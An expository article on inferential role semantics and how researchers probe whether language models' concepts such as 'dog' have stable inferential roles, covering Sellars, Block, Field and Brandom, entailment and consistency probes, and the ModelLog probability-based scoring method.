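# Testing whether language models' concepts have stable inferential roles

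## The idea that meaning is a role in inference

Inferential role semantics is the theory in the philosophy of language that a word gets its meaning from the inferences it takes part in. Suppose a speaker points at a pet and says "Rex is a dog", but denies that Rex is an animal and agrees that Rex is a reptile. The speaker might just have strange beliefs about dogs, but after a few more answers like these, most listeners would conclude that the speaker is not using the word "dog" to mean dog.

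Researchers can put the same sort of question to a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. For example, they can test whether it completes "A golden retriever is a" with "dog", "mammal" or "reptile". Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested twelve models on items of this kind. What the answers reveal about meaning depends partly on the theory and partly on how a model produces them.

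An inferential role is the pattern of inferences a word or concept takes part in: what it follows from, what follows from it and what it excludes. For example, "is a dog" follows from "is a golden retriever", implies "is a mammal" and excludes "is a reptile". According to inferential role semantics, also called conceptual role semantics, this pattern gives "dog" its meaning. Murzi and Steinberger (2015), in *Inferentialism*, split the theory into two claims. The first is that a word has its meaning because of its role in inference. The second is that understanding a word is knowing that role. A philosopher could accept the first claim and still doubt that any speaker knows the whole role of any word.

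The theory covers thoughts as well as words. According to it, having the concept dog means being ready to reason from golden retriever to dog and from dog to mammal. Strictly, only whole sentences have inferential roles, because only a sentence makes a claim from which something can follow. A word's role is its contribution to the sentences it appears in, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* explains. This suits testing, because a tester can only show a model sentences or parts of sentences.

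### Roles and links to the world

On the main rival view, "dog" means dog because of some relation between the word and the animals. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* (1991), call this the "Old Testament" story and the role theory the "New Testament" one. David Hume explained the relation through a mental image that a speaker associates with the word and that resembles dogs. Behaviourist psychologists later explained it through conditioning, by which dogs come to cause utterances of "dog". More recent versions, including Fodor's, rely on a lawlike correlation between dogs and uses of the word or of a symbol in the mind.

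One old argument against the word-to-world view comes from the logician Gottlob Frege. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both name the planet Venus. Yet a person can deny that the Morning Star is the Evening Star without contradicting herself, which would be impossible if the two phrases had the same meaning. So their meaning must involve more than the link to Venus. Role theorists say the phrases differ in meaning because they support different inferences, such as "rises in the morning", which follows only from the first.

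Another argument uses the example of a camera that beeps whenever a dog walks past. The camera has a reliable link to dogs, but nobody would credit it with the concept dog. It does not understand that a dog is a mammal, or that a dog is not a reptile. The Internet Encyclopedia makes the same point with a thermostat and the concept red. The argument gives a reason to think that a link to dogs is not enough for meaning, but it leaves open whether inferences would be enough without one.

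Each view also suits some words better than others. Murzi and Steinberger point out that names and observation words such as "red" fit the word-to-world account, since they have something to correlate with. "And" does not correlate with anything, but its rules of inference are easy to state. From "Rex is old and Rex is tired" one may infer either half, and from the two halves one may infer the whole. "Dog" falls somewhere in between, because people learn it by looking at dogs, but it also has a place in a system of classification.

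Word-to-world theorists and role theorists can agree that "dog" refers to dogs and that dogs are mammals, but they disagree about whether reference explains inference or inference explains reference. A word-to-world theorist would say that people infer "mammal" from "dog" because the word already refers to dogs, which are mammals. A role theorist would say that the word refers to dogs because of how people reason with it. A tester who maps a language model's inferences is therefore examining the meanings of its words directly if the role theorist is right, but gathering at best indirect evidence of them if the word-to-world theorist is right.

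### The relations that make up a role

One claim entails another when the first cannot be true unless the second is. "Rex is a golden retriever" entails "Rex is a dog". It does not entail "Rex likes children", no matter how many golden retrievers do, because a golden retriever could dislike children. Entailment also has a direction. "Rex is a dog" does not entail "Rex is a golden retriever", because Rex could be a poodle.

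Two claims are incompatible when they cannot both be true of the same thing. "Is a mammal" and "is a reptile" are incompatible, but they can both be false, as they are of a trout.

A material inference, such as "Rex is a dog, so Rex is a mammal", is good because of its non-logical words. It fails if "reptile" replaces "mammal". By contrast, "Rex is a dog and Rex is old, so Rex is old" stays good under any consistent replacement of "dog" and "old", because it depends only on "and". The inference from "dog" to "mammal" is an entailment because of how the truth of its two claims is related, and it is material because it depends on those two words. Most of the role of a word like "dog" consists of material inferences.

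How much of that role must a speaker accept to mean dog by "dog"? Small children use the word long before they learn that dogs are mammals. Philosophers give three general answers about how far the meaning of one word depends on the meanings of other words.

- Atomism is the view that a word's meaning depends on no other words.
- Molecularism is the view that it depends on a few others.
- Holism is the view that it depends on all the others in the language.

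Fodor was such a thorough atomist that he accepted there could be a mind with only one belief, according to Ned Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic*. Block's example of a molecularist claim is that "chase" means "try to catch", which connects the word to only two or three others. Holists think such connections extend further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) follows a chain of inferential connections from "squirrel" to "animal" to "koala" to "Australia". "Dog" could join the chain at "animal".

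Inferential role semantics rules out atomism, since a word unconnected to any others would have no inferences to take part in. Whether it leads to molecularism or holism depends on which inferences count towards meaning, and role theorists disagree about this.

### What a language model gives a tester

A language model works with tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "A golden retriever is a", it divides a total probability of one among "dog", "mammal", "great", "friendly" and thousands of other tokens. A tester with full access to the model can read these probabilities directly.

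These numbers should not be read as degrees of belief, because all the possible next words share a total probability of 1. A golden retriever is certainly a dog and certainly a mammal, but if "dog" has a probability of 0.6, "mammal" can have at most 0.4. Richardson and colleagues give an example from a very small model, SmolLM2-135M. After "A computer is not an", "airplane" had a probability of 0.0055, and after "A computer is an", it had about 0.00003. Read as a degree of belief, the first number would mean that the model thinks a computer almost certainly is an airplane. Comparing the two numbers is more informative, since "airplane" is about 170 times as probable where it makes the sentence true. Both numbers are small because many other words would also fit. Richardson and colleagues estimate about 53 plausible continuations in the first case and 61 in the second. They therefore rescale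 the probabilities before applying any logical test to them.

The other method is to ask the model a question and look at its answer. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models. They read the probability of a word or sentence directly from each model, and they also prompted the model with a question about the same material, such as which word was most likely to come next. Direct measurement generally did as well as prompting or better, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure on a prompt does not prove that it lacks the relevant knowledge.

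Hu and Levy tested models that are now old, and they asked about language: grammar, likely next words and which events are plausible. The size of the gap they found may not carry over to newer models or to questions about other things, such as "Is a golden retriever a mammal?" Their warning still applies, because a model may give a wrong answer only because of how the question was asked. Testers often cannot check this against the model's probabilities, since companies restrict access to them. Two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped giving out the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models.

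The same question can also get different answers by chance. To produce an answer, software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is called sampling. A tester can turn off the random draw so that the software always takes the most probable token, but a commercial service may still return different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that the service processes many users' requests in batches, and that the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add up numbers. Because the chips round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different sum. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is more probable.

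A change of wording gives the model a different text to continue, and so a different set of probabilities. Suppose a model says on Monday that a golden retriever is a mammal and on Tuesday that it is not. This does not yet show that the role of "golden retriever" has changed. The tester first has to repeat both questions often enough to see whether the difference is more than noise, and then check whether it comes from the wording.

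### Base models and models that answer questions

Developers train language models in stages, and a tester needs to know which stage a model has reached. In pre-training, developers train a model to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, they refine the base model with examples of good responses and with rewards for desirable outputs. They train some models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering.

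Models with a common origin can diverge, as the Olmo 3 family shows. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model and two models trained further from it: Olmo 3 Instruct, which gives short, direct answers, and Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length first. Someone who wants to know what "dog" means to Olmo 3 therefore has at least three models to test, and the results may differ.

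Base models are hard to test by asking them questions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that a base model's output is a plausible continuation of a text and should not count as an attempt at a correct answer. Good textbooks contain wrong answers followed by explanations of the mistake, so a base model trained on them may complete a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong. By the same reasoning, "A golden retriever is a reptile" could begin a lesson on common errors in zoology. Post-training instead teaches the model from responses that carry out the user's instruction. Chan and colleagues conclude that findings about how base models reason do not automatically hold for post-trained ones.

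This objection is stronger against tests of reasoning skill than against tests of inferential role. An inferential role is a pattern, so a tester can study how a base model's probabilities shift across many sentences without assuming that the model is trying to be right. But she has to show that the pattern belongs to the word "dog" and is not a by-product of the kinds of text in which such sentences appear. Richardson and colleagues studied only pre-trained models, so their results face this difficulty. Their results also provide little direct evidence about the post-trained models that most people use.

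### The question and Fodor's challenge

A probe is a set of questions or sentence completions that tests which inferences a model accepts. (Elsewhere in AI research, "probe" often means a small classifier trained on a model's internal states.) Can a tester use probes to find the inferential role of a model's concept, such as dog? And is that role stable, meaning the same across wordings, tasks, conversations and model versions?

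Fodor and Lepore argued that if some of a word's inferences help fix its meaning, it is hard to find a principled reason to exclude any of the others. Any difference in beliefs about dogs would then change what "dog" means, and almost no two speakers, or even one speaker at two different times, would mean the same thing by it.

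## What belongs to a concept's inferential role

Philosophers who agree that "dog" gets its meaning from its inferential role can still disagree about what the role includes. It clearly includes concluding that a dog is a mammal, but it is less clear whether it also includes recognising a dog in the street, expecting it to bark or calling it in for dinner. The main accounts differ on these points largely because their proponents wanted a theory of meaning to explain different things.

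### Sellars: moves into, within and out of language

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars wanted to explain meaning without assuming that speakers first have thoughts and then put them into words. Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, starts with a child who makes noises that sound like words. They become words only when the child has learned how they function in the language, which involves three types of behaviour:

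- Moves into language respond to something the speaker perceives. She sees a golden retriever and says "That's a dog."
- Moves within language go from one claim to another, as when she adds "So it's a mammal."
- Moves out of language lead to action. She says "I'll let the dog out" and opens the door.

The child does not need to know any rules to do this. Her parents know how the word ought to function, and they correct her until her behaviour fits. Sellars thinks learning which combinations to avoid matters far more than learning which ones to produce. For "dog", learning never to call Rex both a dog and a reptile would matter more than learning to go on from calling him a dog to calling him a mammal.

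According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, Sellars also held that people who state a word's meaning are classifying the word by its function. On his analysis, someone who says that the German word "Hund" means dog is saying that "Hund" does in German roughly what "dog" does in English, although she seems to be relating the word to a further object, its meaning. A chess player might classify a piece by its function in the same way, by explaining that an oddly carved piece is a pawn.

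Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never makes clear what these moves and transitions are. This is a practical problem for anyone testing a language model, because a model that completes "A dog is a" with "mammal" produces one sentence and may not have moved from one claim to another.

### Harman, Block and Field: roles in one thinker's mind

Gilbert Harman, another American philosopher, thought a theory of meaning should begin with thinking and leave communication for later. His reason, which Sellars reports with approval, is that people communicate thoughts, so a theory of communication presupposes an account of what thoughts are. For Harman, a concept's role is its role in a person's thinking, including its connections to what she sees and does. The role of the concept red includes its use in perceiving red things, and the role of the concept danger includes its effect on action.

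Ned Block wanted a theory of meaning that psychologists could use. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, defines a sentence's role as its causal role in reasoning and deliberation. To see what this means, suppose a thinker's mind contains the sentence "If Rex is a dog, Rex is a mammal". (Block's own example is about a cat called Felix.) According to Block, the "if" has its meaning because of effects like these:

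- Together with "Rex is a dog", the sentence tends to produce "Rex is a mammal".
- Together with "Rex is not a mammal", it tends to block "Rex is a dog" and produce "Rex is not a dog".
- Together with the question "Is Rex a mammal?", it tends to start a search for "Rex is a dog".

Only some of a thought's effects belong to its inferential role. Block compares this to the culinary role of herring, which includes the effects of herring on human dinners but not on penguins. Similarly, two people who both reason from "dog" to "mammal" do not mean different things by "dog" just because one reasons more slowly.

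Block thinks psychology needs roles because what a thought refers to does not always explain what a person does. If he thinks "I am about to be run over", he will jump. If he thinks "Ned Block is about to be run over" but has forgotten who he is, he may not move. Both thoughts are about the same man, but they have different roles. Block also thinks roles cannot explain everything about meaning, because he accepts Hilary Putnam's argument about Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the liquid called "water" is not H2O. A person on Earth and her exact double on Twin Earth reason in the same way but refer to different liquids. Block therefore divides meaning into two factors, a role inside the head and a relation to things outside it.

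Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, gives another argument for roles, based on how people learn scientific terms. Nobody can define "force", "mass" and "momentum" without using other words from the same group. Students learn them together, by using them to solve problems.

Hartry Field gives the most precise version, defining the role of a thought p as the function that gives the probability of p given each other thought q. For "Rex is a dog", the function might give 1 for "Rex is a golden retriever", 0 for "Rex is a reptile" and 0.2 for "Rex is a mammal". Two thoughts have the same role only if their functions agree for every q, so if another thinker's function gives 0.3 for "Rex is a mammal", her thought has a different role. Fodor and Lepore reject this definition, but it shows how demanding sameness of role can be.

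The definition is attractive partly because it covers conclusive inferences and weak evidence with a single measure, but it is very different from how people think. Harman calculated that someone who updated her beliefs this way would need about a billion conditional probabilities to handle thirty pieces of evidence, because thirty claims that may each be true or false can combine in 2³⁰ ways. Block adds that adjusting probabilities does not explain how anyone thinks of a new hypothesis.

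Language models compute conditional probabilities of words, but Field's definition requires conditional probabilities of claims. To apply it, a tester would have to find out how likely the model takes "Rex is a dog" to be once it has the information that Rex is a mammal.

### Brandom: what a speaker takes on by making a claim

Robert Brandom built on Sellars's account, especially the part about moves within language. He describes a parrot that, much like the camera that beeps at dogs, says "That's red" whenever it sees something red. According to Brandom, the parrot lacks the practical skill of telling what follows from applying the concept and what applying it follows from.

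Brandom describes a claim's role by how making it changes the speaker's standing with other people. By saying "Rex is a dog", a speaker commits herself to "Rex is a mammal". She also gains some entitlement to "Rex has four legs", though she would have to withdraw that if Rex had lost one. She loses any entitlement to "Rex is a reptile", because the two claims are incompatible. Blouw's doctoral thesis, *Inferential Role Semantics for Natural Language* (University of Waterloo, 2017), illustrates the idea with someone who says she likes most kinds of dogs. If anyone asks, she ought to admit that she likes at least some animals. If she refuses, other people may correct her or stop listening.

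Brandom talks about commitments because people can use words wrongly, and a theory of meaning should account for this. Suppose a speaker who has never heard the word "mammal" calls Rex a dog. She cannot infer that Rex is a mammal, so a record of the inferences she is disposed to make would omit this one. On Brandom's account, calling Rex a dog still commits her to his being a mammal, and a zoologist could hold her to that.

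Brandom also stresses that what follows from a claim depends on what else the speaker accepts. For example, "it's red" is a reason to think that a raspberry is ripe but that a blackberry is not, because blackberries turn red before they turn black. The role of "red" is therefore more like a rule for getting from a speaker's other commitments to conclusions, and cannot be a fixed list of conclusions. If a tester asks a model "The berry is red. Is it ripe?", neither answer is correct without more information. Two models might answer differently only because one treats raspberries as the typical case and the other blackberries.

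In a lecture at Lund University, *Logic and the Structure of Reasons* (2025), Brandom distinguishes implication and incompatibility from the practice of inferring, and credits Harman with the argument for this distinction. If someone believes Rex is a dog and then sees him hatch from an egg, "Rex is a dog" still implies "Rex is a mammal", but she should stop believing that he is a dog rather than conclude that he is a mammal. So if a model denies that Rex is a mammal after reading that he hatched from an egg, this does not prove that its role for "dog" lacks the inference to "mammal".

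### Getting entailment from incompatibility

The usual definition of entailment relies on truth. This is awkward for a role theorist like Brandom, who wants to explain truth and reference in terms of inference. He therefore starts with incompatibility and defines entailment from it. In the version the logician Fermueller sets out, p entails q when everything incompatible with q is also incompatible with p. In set notation, I(q) is a subset of I(p), where I(p) is the set of claims incompatible with p. The idea is that a more specific claim rules out everything a more general one does, and usually more.

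Suppose a tester has a list of three claims about Rex: that he is a reptile, that he is a stone and that he is a cat. "Rex is a mammal" excludes the first two, and "Rex is a dog" excludes all three. Since "dog" excludes everything that "mammal" excludes, "dog" entails "mammal", but "mammal" does not entail "dog" because it does not exclude "cat".

If the tester drops "cat" from the list, "dog" and "mammal" both exclude only "reptile" and "stone". By the definition, each then entails the other, so they look equivalent, but only because the list no longer includes a claim that distinguishes them. To separate "golden retriever" from "dog", the tester would need another claim, such as "Rex is a poodle".

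Even the list of three has a flaw. On that list, "Rex is a reptile" excludes only stone and cat, and "Rex is a dog" excludes both of those. By the definition, then, "dog" entails "reptile", which is absurd. The tester can fix this by adding a fourth claim, "Rex is a mammal", which is incompatible with "reptile" but not with "dog":

| Claim about Rex | Excludes reptile? | Excludes stone? | Excludes cat? | Excludes mammal? |
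|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mammal | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reptile | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With all four claims, the only entailment between different rows is from "dog" to "mammal", as it should be.

A finite probe therefore finds a role only relative to the claims it tests. Adding a claim to the list can reveal that an apparent entailment fails, but it can never create a new one, so an incomplete list can only lead to too many entailments. If a tester finds that "cat" is compatible with "mammal" but not with "dog", and she has recorded the incompatibilities correctly, then "mammal" does not entail "dog". If she finds that "dog" entails "mammal", this means only that she has not yet found a counterexample.

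Testing claims in pairs is not always enough either. Any two of the claims "it is a blackberry", "it is red" and "it is ripe" can be true of the same berry, but all three cannot. Fermueller's definition covers such cases because it applies to sets of claims as well as single claims. Testing groups of three takes much more work, since twenty claims make 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three.

### Three choices in designing a probe

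When a tester chooses a probe's questions and decides how to score the answers, she takes a position on the disagreements between these accounts, even if she has not thought about them.

A researcher has to decide whether to test for the inferences a model accepts or the ones it ought to accept. If a model consistently classes dogs as reptiles, that inference is part of the role "dog" actually has in the model, even though an answer key would mark it wrong. Block left this choice open. He thought an ideal reasoner would be too unlike real people, but he was also reluctant to make word meanings include common fallacies, such as the gambler's belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely.

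It can also be hard to tell a mistake from a difference in meaning. Block gives the example of people who mistake coyotes for dogs. If a model calls coyotes "dogs", it may have the ordinary concept and apply it wrongly, or it may have a broader concept that includes coyotes and apply it correctly. Drawing on a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke, Block points out that a speaker's answers could be the same in both cases. A tester who uses an answer key settles the matter in advance by counting every answer that differs from the key as an error. The tester can do this whether or not norms bind the model itself, since anything can be compared with a standard.

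Another decision is whether to include inferences whose conclusions are only probable. Block compares the step from "tiger" to "animal" with the step from "tiger" to "dangerous" and asks whether they differ in kind. Field's definition includes both. Sellars's material inferences include both the one from "red" to "coloured" and the one from "It is raining" to "The street will be wet", although someone could have covered the street. Defining entailment in terms of incompatibility is stricter. For example, "Rex is a dog" does not entail "Rex has four legs", because it is compatible with "Rex has three legs".

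A strict probe may leave out too much. Block argues that if only inferences that are good by definition count, "cat" and "dog" end up with the same meaning. Both imply "animal" and both exclude "stone". They also exclude each other, but this distinguishes them only within one speaker's language, because swapping the two words everywhere would leave the pattern unchanged. To compare two speakers by that pattern, one would already need to know which word in one speaker's language matches "cat" in the other's. Probable inferences, such as the one from "cat" to "can purr", could distinguish the two words. Testers usually match words by their spelling, which is reasonable in practice but assumes part of what they are trying to find out.

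Sellars and Brandom resist the view that every material inference is a formally valid argument with a hidden premise. On that view, "Rex is a dog, so Rex is a mammal" is short for an argument that includes "All dogs are mammals". Corfield, in *Brandom and material inference*, takes their reason to be that speakers would need an implausible number of premises, such as one for each pair of colours stating that nothing is both all over. A hundred colours would require 4,950 such premises. Corfield asks whether the problem arises only because they consider too narrow a range of logics. A tester can mostly ignore this dispute, because a model with the hidden premise and a model without it could give the same answers.

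The remaining choice is whether to test only links between sentences or also links to perception and action. Block calls Harman's roles "long-armed" because they include the objects that a person sees and handles. Harman also counts the role that "elm" has for experts as part of its role for a speaker who cannot tell an elm from a beech. Block's own roles are "short-armed" and include nothing outside the body. He suspects that the difference may be merely verbal, since the external part of Harman's roles seems to cover the same thing as Block's separate factor of reference.

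Even short-armed roles include more than most probes test, because they run from the senses through reasoning to behaviour. If a model takes in and produces only text, its concepts' roles in Block's sense begin and end with text, and a written probe could in principle cover all of them. If a model also accepts images, a written probe misses part of the role, because the model might answer every written question about dogs correctly and still label photographs of lizards "dog". On the accounts of Sellars, Harman and Block, that mislabelling would be a difference in the role of "dog".

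### Modelling inferential roles with a neural network

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue that Brandom's theory explains language models better than distributional semantics, the view that a word's meaning comes from the contexts in which it appears. One of their reasons is that Brandom's theory can be applied without first deciding whether a model has intentions or a mind. They mostly argue from how the models work and what the theory requires, and they say that their claims need more empirical support. Even if they are right about models in general, researchers would still have to find out what role a particular word has in a particular model.

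Blouw's thesis, for which Brandom was the external examiner, models inferential roles more directly, using a neural network. Blouw trained the network on pairs of sentences in which one follows from the other. One part of the network combines the words of the first sentence, following its grammatical structure, into a list of numbers that represents the whole sentence. Another part uses those numbers to produce a second sentence that should follow from the first. Blouw could get several conclusions from one sentence by giving this second part different grammatical structures to fill. Starting from "Some kids are wrestling on an inflatable raft", the network produced a set of connected sentences, which Blouw treats as a model of part of the original sentence's role.

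Blouw tested the network on sentences that were not in its training data and collected ratings of how plausible its inferences were. He also changed individual words in a sentence about a boy sleeping in a car to see how the conclusions changed. This is a natural way to study what a single word contributes to a sentence's inferential role. A tester could do the same with "Rex is a dog" by replacing "dog" with "golden retriever" or "reptile".

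Blouw gives mixed answers to the three design questions. He thinks a sentence's role determines what its hearers ought to infer, but he also uses it to predict what they probably will infer, assuming they are rational and cooperative. He treats these expectations as probable, so what he calls entailments need not be strict. His theory includes perception and action, but his network connects sentences only with other sentences. He calls the model a small but important step. He trained it specifically on examples of inference, so its success is evidence that a network can learn inferential roles when trained to do so. It is weaker evidence about a base model, which has no such training and may learn the same inferences only in part.

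## How entailment and incompatibility probes work

Blouw trained a network specifically to draw inferences. Most testers instead take a model someone else trained, ask it many small questions and score the answers. To do this for "dog", a tester chooses some neighbouring words, writes questions that connect them, collects the model's answers and decides what counts as a good one.

### Choosing words and writing items

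A probe of "dog" needs at least one narrower word, one broader word and one word that "dog" excludes, such as "golden retriever", "mammal" and "reptile". Testers can take hundreds of such sets from a database. Richardson and colleagues used Open English WordNet, which arranges words in a hierarchy from specific to general, and YAGO, which holds facts about named things such as cities. A program can follow the hierarchy up from "golden retriever" to "dog" to "mammal" to find entailments, and look at neighbouring branches to find incompatibilities. It then puts the words into a template to make sentences such as "A golden retriever is a dog".

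Many automatically generated items are flawed. A "bat" can be an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and the hierarchy contains obscure words that may not appear in a model's training data. Richardson and colleagues used another language model to remove items that were ungrammatical, ambiguous, obscure or false, which left between 915 and 1,468 of the 2,000 candidates for each rule. The word they measured also had to be a single token, and different companies' models split words differently. For one rule, this left 514 items for Google's Gemma 3 models but 369 for Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, so the three families were not tested on quite the same items.

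Many other probes use a format called natural language inference, which pairs a premise with a hypothesis. The model must label each pair "entailment" if the premise entails the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise contradicts it and "neutral" if it does neither. For the premise "Rex is a dog", the right label is entailment for "Rex is a mammal", contradiction for "Rex is a reptile" and neutral for "Rex is a golden retriever".

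These labels can be looser than entailment and incompatibility. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), paid workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote three more captions: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) includes an example that pairs "Two women are hiking in the wilderness" with "There are two women in the living room" as a contradiction. Both sentences could be true of different women, so they conflict only if they describe the same photograph. Naming the subject, as in "Rex is a dog", avoids this problem.

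Even experts disagree about labels. For *Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025), three team members each wrote an entailed, a contradictory and a neutral sentence for each of 31 sentences from mathematics papers, which made 279 pairs. Some of the labels were debatable. For example, if a paper says that its axioms "resemble" those of a known theory, readers may disagree about whether the axioms are the same.

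### Collecting the answers

A tester can ask a model for a label, ask it a yes-or-no question, or read the probabilities it gives to words such as "dog" and "mammal" after "A golden retriever is a". The choice affects how much of a concept's inferential role the probe can find.

In one of the sentence-pair prompts in *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), the model has to choose between "entailment" and "other". "Other" covers both contradiction and neutral, so after "Rex is a dog", a model would give the same answer for "Rex is a reptile" and "Rex is a golden retriever", and the tester would learn nothing about what "dog" excludes. A plain "no" is ambiguous in the same way. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by offering a third option, "cannot be determined".

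Sample answers in a prompt can also change what a model counts as an entailment. One prompt in *Metaphor and Large Language Models* gives "I am friendly" as an entailment of "I am open". An open person could be unfriendly, so a model that follows this example will accept inferences that are only plausible. That may suit a tester who counts probable inferences as part of a concept's inferential role, but it would mislead one who wants strict entailments.

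If a model replies in full sentences, the tester has to turn each reply into a label. De Paiva and colleagues used a program that counted keywords in the first sentence of each reply, and they treated replies that fitted no label as neutral. With this method, some "neutral" answers may only be failures to follow the format.

### Correct answers and consistent answers

The simplest way to score a probe is to compare each answer with an answer key. A second way is to compare the model's answers with one another. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) calls a prediction incorrect if it disagrees with the known facts, and predictions inconsistent if together they break a rule.

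Suppose a model accepts that golden retrievers are dogs, that all dogs are reptiles, and that golden retrievers are reptiles. Two of these answers are false, but all three are consistent with one another. If the model instead denies that golden retrievers are reptiles, its answers become more accurate but inconsistent.

A tester can check a model's consistency using sentences that nobody has labelled. Li and colleagues took groups of three sentences in which a model judged that the first entailed the second and the second contradicted the third. The first should then contradict the third. The model scored about 90% on labelled pairs, yet it broke this rule in about 46% of the groups. It was an early model, but in 2026 *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* also found that high accuracy does not guarantee the same answer when the tester reformulates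 a question.

Testing for consistency is a good way to study inferential roles because it does not assume that "dog" has the same meaning for the model as for the tester. However, very different roles can be equally consistent, including one in which dogs are reptiles. A consistency score can show that a model's answers fit together, but the tester has to read the answers to see what role they describe.

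These are the rules that testers use most often here:

| Rule | Example | How a model breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "A golden retriever is a dog" and "A golden retriever is not a dog" | It accepts both or rejects both |
| Forward implication | If a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal | It accepts "dog" and rejects "mammal" |
| Transitivity | If a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, a golden retriever is a mammal | It accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion |
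| Mutual exclusivity | "A golden retriever is a mammal" and "A golden retriever is a reptile" | It accepts both |
| Symmetry of contradiction | If "Rex is a mammal" contradicts "Rex is a reptile", the reverse also holds | It finds a contradiction in only one order |

Forward implication tests a material inference directly, because the model has to supply the link from dog to mammal itself. In transitivity, the tester also measures whether the model accepts that every dog is a mammal.

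Li and colleagues add rules for neutral pairs. For example, if "Rex is a pet" is neutral towards "Rex is a dog", and "Rex is a dog" contradicts "Rex is a reptile", then "Rex is a pet" cannot entail "Rex is a reptile", because some pets are dogs. A simpler rule is that every sentence entails itself. When de Paiva and colleagues paired sentences with themselves, models almost always labeled the pairs correctly, with 3 errors in one run of 2,312 pairs. In one error, the model's output stated that the two sentences were identical but labeled the pair neutral.

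A model can satisfy an "if-then" rule just by rejecting its premise, the "if" part. For example, a model that denies that a golden retriever is a dog cannot break the rule that if it is a dog, it is a mammal. Li and colleagues therefore report two violation rates. The global rate counts violations across all items, so a model could lower it by rejecting more premises. The conditional rate counts only items where the model accepts the premise. If a model accepts the premise in 10 of 100 items and breaks the rule in 6 of those, its global rate is 6% and its conditional rate is 60%.

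### ModelLog: scoring a rule with probabilities

Richardson and colleagues' ModelLog method scores rules using a base model's token probabilities. This preserves whether the model strongly or barely favoured "yes", which a yes-or-no answer does not show.

The method first turns each prediction into an event that is either true or false. For example, one event is that "dog" is an acceptable continuation of "A golden retriever is a", and another is that "mammal" is. Both events can be true, even though only one word can come next.

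The tester then needs a probability for each event. The raw token probabilities are too low for this purpose, so ModelLog rescales them with the formula

calibrated probability = σ(logit(p) + C)

Here p is the token's raw probability, and logit(p) is the logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p). The function σ turns log odds back into a probability. C measures how widely the model spreads its predictions. To calculate it, Richardson and colleagues take the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 95%, and compute the entropy of that set. So e^C is roughly the number of plausible continuations, and adding C to the log odds multiplies the odds by e^C.

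For example, if a model splits its probability equally among 50 continuations, each has a probability of 0.02, or odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying by 50 gives odds of 50 to 49, or a calibrated probability of about 0.51. A word with average probability among the plausible continuations therefore scores near one half, and more probable words score higher.

The next step is weighted model counting. ("Model" is the logician's word here for an assignment of true and false that satisfies a formula, and has nothing to do with language models.) The tester lists every combination of true and false, multiplies the probabilities within each combination and adds up the combinations that satisfy the rule. Suppose the calibrated probabilities are 0.9 for "dog" and 0.6 for "mammal", and the rule is that "dog" implies "mammal":

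| "Dog" acceptable? | "Mammal" acceptable? | Weight | Satisfies the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | Yes |

The total for the three satisfying rows is 0.64, or 1 − 0.9 × 0.4. This is the model's satisfaction of the rule.

It sounds like a fair score, but three of the four combinations satisfy the rule, so a model that gave every event a probability of 0.5 would score 0.75. Richardson and colleagues use this figure as a chance baseline and define their main score, rho, as

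rho = (satisfaction − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A rho of 1 means perfect satisfaction, and 0 means no better than chance. In this example, rho is (0.64 − 0.75) / 0.25 = −0.44, so the model does worse than chance. Richardson and colleagues also report a simpler measure, the share of items on which satisfaction exceeds the baseline.

The baseline is 7/8 for transitivity, because only one of eight combinations breaks that rule, and 1/2 for negation. Low values of rho are therefore hard to compare across rules. The lowest possible rho is −1 for negation, −3 for forward implication and −7 for transitivity, so a few bad transitivity items can lower an average much more than a few bad negation items.

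### What rho measures

For negation, exactly one of the two events should be true. Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.8 after "A golden retriever is a" and 0.2 after "A golden retriever is not a". Satisfaction is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and rho is (0.68 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.36.

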